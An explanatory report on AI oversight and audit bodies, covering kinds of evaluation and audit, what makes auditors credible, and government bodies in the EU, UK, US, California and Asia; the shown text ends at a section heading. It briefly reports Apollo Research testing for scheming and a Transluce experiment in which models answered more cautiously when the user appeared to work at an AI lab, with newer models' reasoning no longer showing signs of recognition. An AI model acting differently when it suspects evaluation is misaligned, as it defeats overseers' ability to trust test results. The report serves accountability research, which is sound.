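# AI oversight and audit bodies: how they are designed and what makes them credible

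## What are AI oversight and audit bodies, and why does their credibility matter?

AI oversight and audit bodies are organisations that check AI developers or their systems on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. Some are government agencies with the power to fine a company. Others are public research institutes, accounting firms, small non-profits or departments inside the developers. Much of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

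AI oversight and audit bodies are needed because developers hold evidence about their models that outsiders cannot see. A developer has the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), the results of internal tests and the reports of incidents. An outsider can type questions into the released product and read what the company chooses to publish. A minister, or a hospital thinking of buying the product, therefore cannot directly check a company's claim that its model is safe in some respect, and has to rely on an intermediary who has examined the evidence. Most of the evidence the public gets comes from evaluations by the company itself or by vendors it chooses. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on such evaluations, which is a little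 too strong because government institutes also test some models before release.

A minister who relies on an intermediary still has to decide whether to believe it, and the intermediary's evidence is usually just as secret as the company's.

### Kinds of check

People in this field use the words "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, and Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that this would make them lose their meaning. To see how they differ, suppose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, announces that its model refuses at least 99% of requests for help making a chemical weapon, and that the filter responsible runs on every copy of the model the company operates.

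An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might send Larkfield's model 2,000 requests for weapons help, some blunt and some disguised as fiction or homework, and count 1,990 refusals. That is a refusal rate of 99.5 per cent, and allowing for sampling error, the true rate for requests of this sort is between roughly 99.1 and 99.7 per cent. The result is consistent with the claim for these requests, but a determined attacker would use requests that are not on the evaluator's list. The model's behaviour may also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. Answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects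 were small on average, but the visible reasoning of newer models no longer contains the signs of recognition that sometimes appeared in that of older models.

Verification means checking a specific claim against evidence, in this case the claim that the filter runs on every copy. Questioning the public product could not settle this, because Larkfield might keep an unfiltered copy for its own staff. A verifier would need a list of the running servers and their settings, and some assurance that the list was complete.

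An audit is a broader, structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a documented judgement. Larkfield's auditor would ask who wrote the test requests, whether staff ran them on the version that shipped, what anyone did about the ten failures, and who could overrule the safety team. The auditor might find the 99 per cent figure accurate and still conclude that the company had broken its own safety policy. An audit's conclusion depends heavily on its criteria. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, noted that evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor, and that readers cannot understand or compare these evaluations unless the auditor discloses their scope and method.

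Certification is a formal statement, usually for a fixed period, that a system or company has met a published standard. A certificate would let the hospital buy Larkfield's model without reading the audit. But the hospital wouldn't know from the certificate whether the standard was demanding enough, and the certificate would become outdated as Larkfield changed the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a recent attempt to address the second problem by retesting AI agents every quarter. The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company jointly offer this service, which combines a certificate for the agents with an established examination of a firm's controls.

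Checks also differ in who does them. In a first-party check, Larkfield examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer or business partner examines it, typically before a purchase. In a third-party check, the auditor or evaluator neither built the system nor is buying it. A third party can still depend on Larkfield, which may have picked it, paid it and helped to draw up its test plan.

### Kinds of body

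A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. An AI safety or security institute is a government research body that tests models, usually without power to compel or punish anyone. Examples are Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, founded as the US AI Safety Institute and later called CAISI.

Private and non-profit evaluators do much of the remaining work. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), and Irregular measures how useful a model is for cyberattacks. Firms such as Schellman, which Desai runs, come to AI from cybersecurity certification. A private body that a public authority licenses or designates to assess AI systems is called an independent verification organisation (IVO),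 and the authority is called a designation body. The designation body decides who may act as an auditor, reviews auditors' work and can withdraw their status, but it does not need to test models itself. It does have to decide what qualifies an auditor. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on this question, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results.

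The last kind of body, internal audit, sits inside the company. It is a department that examines an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and it reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. The practice dates from the 1930s and is routine in banks, listed companies and public agencies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) sets out, at three levels, what internal audit would involve at a frontier developer.

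| Level | What the internal auditor examines | How fast the finding goes stale | Friction with model releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour; whether filters hold under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, protection of the weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation, powers to override | Slowly | Low |

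In late 2025, outside assurance consisted mostly of checks at the model level, plus some security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. This gap matters because one level can fail while another works. For example, Larkfield's filter could work perfectly while a thief copied the model's weights and ran them without it.

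Internal auditors have a large advantage in that they can, in principle, see everything in the company, but their audits can lag behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major release every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three releases at once, two of them already superseded. A fully in-house team protects company secrets better than an outside contractor does, but its independence is easier to doubt. Gomez and colleagues consider it most promising for the company to employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see.

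There is already some regulatory pressure for internal audit. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assign and document responsibility for assessing their own risk management, and the results go to the board. A good internal audit gives directors reason to believe their managers, but the public still has to take the directors' word for it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) also warns that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down. Apollo presents itself as the external alternative, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the problem will be familiar to many people who have worked in an office.

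### What credibility consists of

An oversight body is credible when outsiders who cannot see the evidence have good reason to believe what it reports. Reputation is how much people believe it, with or without good reason, so a famous firm may have a better reputation than its methods deserve and a new firm a worse one.

A favourable report is evidence only to the extent that the same body would have issued an unfavourable one if the facts had been bad. Suppose a reader thinks Larkfield's claim is as likely to be false as true. Suppose also that the auditor approves 95 in 100 true claims but also 90 in 100 false ones, because it seldom finds problems or seldom reports them. By Bayes' rule, its approval raises the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. If the auditor approved only 10 in 100 false claims, its approval would raise the reader's confidence to about 90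 per cent. The text of the report could be identical in both cases. Its value as evidence depends on five features of the body that issued it.

Competence comes first because an auditor who cannot recognise a fault will approve it in good faith. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since any role without one goes unexamined. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to weigh controls and evidence, and that neither group can do the other's work by default. Some of the difficulty would remain even for a skilled team. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build a test that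 reliably measures what its designers want to measure.

An auditor is independent when it has nothing to gain from reaching one conclusion over another. Desai's example of an auditor that lacks independence is a firm that helped design the controls it is now reviewing. An overseer can also lose its independence through regulatory capture, a slower and less visible process in which it moves towards the outlook of those it oversees.

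Access covers what an auditor may see and whom they may question, and it is easy to overrate. Chiodo argues that even a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to the people who understand them. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point.

Freedom to report means being able to publish unwelcome findings. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside his company, his proposal let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thought this right to redact was fatal to the proposal, which seems too harsh, because no responsible evaluator would publish instructions for a weapon. The lawyer Lilian Edwards has a better objection, that decisions about what to redact will be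 political and commercial, whatever the technical grounds. Researchers who test models uninvited face a different problem. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that they lack the reporting channels and legal protections that already exist for people who look for flaws in ordinary software.

The fifth feature is consequences for both the auditor and the developer. Auditors have a reason to be careful if they can lose their licence or, like financial auditors, be sued for false assurance. A developer that must act on an audit's findings cannot treat the audit as a formality. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change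 Company Behavior* (2026). Apollo Research took a similar view three years earlier, arguing that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them.

Strength in some of these features does not make up for the absence of another. For bad news to reach the public, the auditor has to see the fault, recognise it, be willing to write it down and be free to publish it. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the public learns of the fault about 66 per cent of the time, but if any step always fails, the public never learns of it. A skilled and honest team that sees only what Larkfield selects will approve whatever Larkfield wants approved. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued similarly in a comment to the NTIA that audits offer more certainty only where the incentives are right and the auditors have enough independence and access. The team's good reputation can even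 do harm, because it leads people to trust an approval that carries no information. Apollo Research listed false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of its own field.

### Two attempts to set conditions

By September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. That month, an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out five conditions for believing the evaluators' results.

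1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment may depend on the findings.
2. Companies should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the board without a filter and to publish, subject only to time-limited redaction on a short list of grounds.
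4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or through the evaluators' funding.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

Of the five features of credibility, the letter is strong on independence, access and freedom to report, and it addresses competence indirectly, through expertise and numbers. It has no condition about consequences, so a company could satisfy all the letter's conditions, receive a damning report, allow its publication and still release the model. The signatories also do not object to the developer paying for the evaluation, provided that the fee does not depend on the result.

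The signatories point to AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, using a hypothetical case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organization funded by their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the AI company. While the man is evaluating that company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's rules miss recent employment and pending job offers, and let donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Tighter drafting could close those gaps. His other objection is harder to address, because evaluators who hope to be invited next year have a reason to be lenient this year, even if they disclose their interests. The signatories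 themselves say their list is incomplete.

Three days before the letter appeared, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, published an article listing eight factors that effective outside assessment will require. Like the letter's signatories, the Center argues that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than an internal review. Bogen co-wrote the article and signed the letter.

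The signatories address companies that have already agreed to let evaluators in, and ask on what terms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) addresses policymakers, who still have to choose among licensed verifiers, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies. It is more concerned with scope, and warns that an assessment regime can overlook the most consequential risks, or the harms that weigh most on ordinary people, and end up shielding companies. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but whose scope is apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor working under that law could meet every condition in the letter and still produce an audit of little use to job applicants.

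### From algorithm audits to the 2026 accord

Researchers could carry out early audits of algorithms without anyone's permission. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through commercial face-analysis products and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The New York law then made one narrow kind of audit compulsory. From 2023 governments founded their own testing institutes, starting with Britain and the United States. By 2025 attention had moved to building a profession and a market. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) examined AI assurance as an emerging field of work in *Going pro?*, and the British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, endorsed outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to developers' internal work.

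In May 2026 several developers agreed to give CAISSI early access to their models, which the accounting firm EY described as a voluntary arrangement. A presidential order in June asked developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). State legislatures also passed laws that year meant to bring in outside assessors. On 29 September, eleven days after the Forum's letter, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Desai, whose firm stands to gain from stricter rules,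 welcomed the promise of outside auditors but pointed out that the text does not define who qualifies as one or what independence requires, or specify how to handle a conflict of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

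## How are government oversight bodies for AI structured?

By early November 2026, the Trump administration had not explained how it would check whether the six companies in the September accord were complying with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A small centre in the US Commerce Department tests AI models, but no company has to give it access. A European Union office can demand access to a model and fine the developer for refusing. Britain's testing institute is larger than the American centre but has no more legal power. California requires developers to disclose how they manage risk and gives state officials some means of checking.

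Government oversight bodies for AI differ in what they can demand of a company and in how much politicians can influence what they find and publish. Both differences matter to outsiders who cannot see the evidence themselves.

### What makes a public body independent

Suppose a government institute tests the model of Larkfield, the hypothetical company with the weapons filter, and finds that the filter is easy to defeat. The result embarrasses both the company and the minister responsible for the institute, who had announced a new data centre with Larkfield's chief executive the week before. Will the public learn of the result?

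An institute's independence depends partly on who can dismiss its head. If a minister can do so at will, the threat of dismissal may be enough to influence the head's decisions. A long fixed term helps, as does a rule that someone other than the minister must agree to a dismissal. For example, the president of the European Central Bank serves a single eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can end it early.

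Funding can similarly give a minister control over the institute. If the institute depends on an annual grant from the minister's own department, the minister can cut the grant next year without giving a reason. That is harder when a parliament approves the funding directly, and harder still when it approves several years' funding at once.

The minister may also be able to veto publication. If so, when the institute publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no fault or found one and did not get permission to report it. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, to publish its forecasts, and gives it complete discretion over how it does its work, so the Treasury cannot hold back a forecast it dislikes. The law also protects the Office's existence, because closing a statutory body takes a vote in the legislature. A minister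 who creates an institute by announcement can rename, merge or close it the same way.

The freedom to publish matters most for a distant reader. The other protections matter largely because a minister who cannot veto a report can still suppress it by threatening the head's job or the body's budget.

Political scientists call these legal protections formal independence, and they study separately whether an agency decides without political direction in practice. The two often differ. Martino Maggetti, who compared regulatory agencies in western Europe in 2007, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its ties to regulators in other countries also mattered. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, using a larger sample in 2013, found that agencies with stronger legal safeguards tended to be more independent in practice. In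 a 1992 study of central banks, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that in developing countries the wording of a bank's statute did little to predict inflation, while the rate at which governments replaced its governor predicted it much better. Turnover among agency heads is a useful sign for outsiders, who can see it even when the pressure behind it is private.

A reasonable argument against too much independence is that voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but not a technical agency, which might pursue its own priorities or succumb to regulatory capture. Much of this worry goes away if ministers choose what the body examines and how to respond to its findings, but have no say in the findings themselves.

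### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 inside its own department for digital policy. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Office is a function of the Commission and has no legal personality or board of its own. Its head is a Commission official, and the Commission formally decides whether to fine a company.

The Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists duties on documentation, information for businesses that build on a model, and copyright, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.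 The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026.

Suppose Larkfield's model is above the threshold, and Larkfield has told the Office that its filter runs on every copy. The Office can require Larkfield to hand over the documents that support this claim. If the documents don't settle the question, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can order Larkfield to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up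 to €300 million.

The Commission can impose that fine for withholding access or supplying misleading information, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. Penalizing withheld access and misleading information may do more for credibility than the size of the fine. An outsider has more reason to believe Larkfield's statement about its filter if Larkfield would face a heavy fine for lying.

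These powers still exist mostly on paper. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, noted that the evaluation unit was small when the powers took effect. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the system also depends on coordination between the AI Office, the rest of the Commission and national authorities, and on technical standards being completed.

The argument for making the Office a separate agency is that the Commission has other interests in its dealings with AI companies. It promotes European industry, and it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office supervises have their headquarters. In September 2025, the Commission delayed a fine on Google's advertising business for several days, reportedly because its own trade commissioner objected, then imposed it at €2.95 billion. Supporters of separation can point to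 the delay, which outsiders could not have predicted from the competition rules, while opponents can point out that the Commission still imposed the fine.

One argument against a separate EU agency for AI is that the treaties already forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. EU case law going back to 1958 also limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to an agency, so a separate AI agency might end up only drafting decisions for the Commission to take. Setting one up would require new legislation and probably take years. The Commission also has decades of experience fining very large companies and defending the fines in court.

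The AI Office could meet part of the concern without leaving the Commission by publishing a summary of its technical findings before the Commission makes a decision. The European Medicines Agency does this with its scientific opinions on drugs, so anyone can see when the Commission's authorisation decision differs from the agency's opinion.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has little formal independence, because no Act of Parliament establishes it and its staff answer to a minister. It also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

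Its record is better than that mark suggests. It publishes results on leading companies' models under its own name. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes one such release, in which the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations from end to end. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

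According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that its American counterpart found. Transformer also credits the British institute with more influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. These ties help bad news reach people who can act on it, but they also make the institute's standing depend on a particular prime minister's goodwill.

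Supporters of this arrangement argue that developers give the institute access because it has no power to punish them. A developer that shows an unfinished model to a regulator may be supplying evidence for a penalty. Showing it to the institute is less risky, and the developer gets skilled testing in return. The list of vulnerabilities fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because the American centre has no power to punish either and apparently found less. The two bodies differ more clearly in funding. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which also counts $5 million from a government loan, puts the British funding at almost six times the American. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million.

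The objection to voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had yet to give the British institute access before release. A developer can also offer one version of a model and withhold another, or provide access too late for thorough testing. The institute therefore has the same reason to be lenient as a private evaluator that hopes to be invited back, and outsiders cannot rule out such leniency.

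Voluntary access is probably more reliable when another body could compel it. Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" to describe how companies cooperate more readily when the state could otherwise force them to. Since August 2026, a company that refuses access to the British institute may still face a demand for access from the EU, though Britain does not control when the EU makes such a demand or what it shares.

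### The American centre, from AISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets measurement standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements in 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Lutnick did not need Congress's consent because the institute had never been written into law.

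In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still joining. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns on his fourth day, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The administration had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

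Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers for early access to their models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the voluntary framework for that access, and gave them 60 days to devise a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. CAISI was not one of the three agencies in charge. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly rules out any power to license models or clear them before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions the choice of lead agencies. The Treasury runs a new clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, while departments with more relevant expertise only advise, and the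 White House chief of staff helps decide which models the framework covers.

About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Some in the administration were worried at the time that people might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

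The halt was only partial. On 8 July CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and later published its findings online. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, appeared the same month. NIST's list of the centre's work later includes an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and guidance for companies on responding to incidents. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although the models in these newer assessments are all Chinese.

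The security argument for the halt has some force, because a detailed account of what a model can break into could help an attacker. It explains less well why CAISI's reports on Chinese models discuss hacking, and the British institute published its GPT-5.5 results without apparent harm. Reports on open-weight models may give less away, since anyone can download and probe those models. Even so, readers can no longer take CAISI's silence about an American model as a sign that it found nothing wrong.

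Politicians of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote to two officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who according to the Journal had helped to order the halt. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the blocked reports, the missing agreements and the directors' departures. He also complained that the centre's reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the centre was supposed to examine under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

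By then Fall had also left, having resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). An official told reporters that his appointment had been interim from the start and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still in that role in November.

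People in Washington respected the centre's technical talent, but nobody was obliged to take its findings into account. Transformer reports that under Fall, the centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government blocked them with export controls, and that Fall reportedly attended the technical briefings. The tests apparently counted for little in the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

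On 29 September, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff.

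The administration's stated reason is coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. This is a reasonable argument, given what happened to Fall's tests. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being nearer the president. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, though none of these reports shows that anyone has changed a finding. The White House may want scientists nearby when it decides what to do about a model, but that doesn't justify letting it decide what the public learns of their results. Because the reporting line is informal, there is no record that would show whether the White House does this.

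The House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private auditors that developers would have to hire. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But it would not by itself stop a president from dismissing a director after four days or guarantee that reports are published, so Congress would have to add those protections to the law.

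Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

### California: companies disclose, the state verifies

The United States has no general federal AI statute, so states have written many of the binding rules. The most influential for frontier developers is California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release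 a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's law. Companies hold most of the expertise and AI changes quickly, so a legislature that writes detailed safety rules now may write bad ones, but waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies means to check it. The law is mainly meant to produce information that will help legislators write better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

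Verification takes several forms. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public never sees. Employees who report a serious danger have legal protection against retaliation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Office answers to the governor, but Californians elect the attorney general separately, so a governor who wanted to protect a company could not simply order the state to drop a case.

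Still, the state verifies much less than the slogan suggests. The law gives no California official the right to test a model or enter a company's premises, and it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Suppose Larkfield's published framework promises monthly tests of its filter, and the company quietly stops running them. The state would probably find out only from a whistleblower or after an accident. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, although they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A penalty of $1 million is also small compared with the EU's 3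 per cent of turnover.

### Asia and the United Nations

Asian governments mostly rely on softer instruments, with China the main exception. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and sets no penalties for private companies, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe. Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to the IPA, a public agency for information technology. On 30 October 2026 it released an evaluation which found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISSI has examined the same model, so readers can compare the two evaluations to check for political influence. Singapore also prefers guidance and keeps its safety institute at a university. South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute with modest fines,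 and a safety institute inside a government-funded research laboratory. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. This gives the regulator far more power before release than any Western body has, but it answers to the Communist Party and checks for political content as well as safety, so outsiders can learn little about a chatbot's safety from its approval.

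In September 2026, twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance, while OpenAI promoted a rival set of rules under American leadership, according to the newsletter article *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the twenty. This is a serious obstacle because most frontier developers are based in those two countries, and international inspectors can go only where a government admits them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such proposals, inspects nuclear sites under agreements that each state has signed. It also has physical material to count, whereas AI inspectors would first have to agree on what to measure. An existing group of government institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is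 working on shared testing methods but doesn't carry out inspections. Even without American or Chinese consent, a watchdog could compare the findings of national institutes and publish the disagreements, since this wouldn't require inspectors.

### The main bodies compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Political control | Funding | Publication |
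|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act and a Commission decision | Can demand information and access, and evaluate models; the Commission can order changes and fine up to 3% of turnover | Part of the Commission, which takes the final decisions | Commission budget | No general duty to publish technical findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in statute | None; access is voluntary | Part of a minister's department | About $80–90 million a year, through the department | Regularly publishes results on leading companies' models |
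| CAISSI (US) | None in statute; bill pending | None; access is voluntary | Commerce Department, with staff reportedly also answering informally to the White House | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Since June 2026, assessments of Chinese models and general guidance |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Senate Bill 53 | Receive incident reports and risk summaries; can seek up to $1 million per violation; no right to test models | The Office answers to the governor; voters elect the attorney general | State budget | Companies publish their frameworks; the Office issues anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
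| Japan's AI Safety Institute | None of its own; part of the IPA | None | Government, through the IPA | Through the IPA | Publishes some evaluations of named models |

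## Which tasks should governments keep, and which can private auditors do?

The EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models with a team of 36 people, and the American testing centre runs on about $10 million a year. Bodies this small cannot examine every model, filter and company policy themselves, so legislators want private auditors to do some of the work. The difficulty is deciding which tasks a government can hand over while still being able to check the auditors' work.

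### Three ways to divide the work

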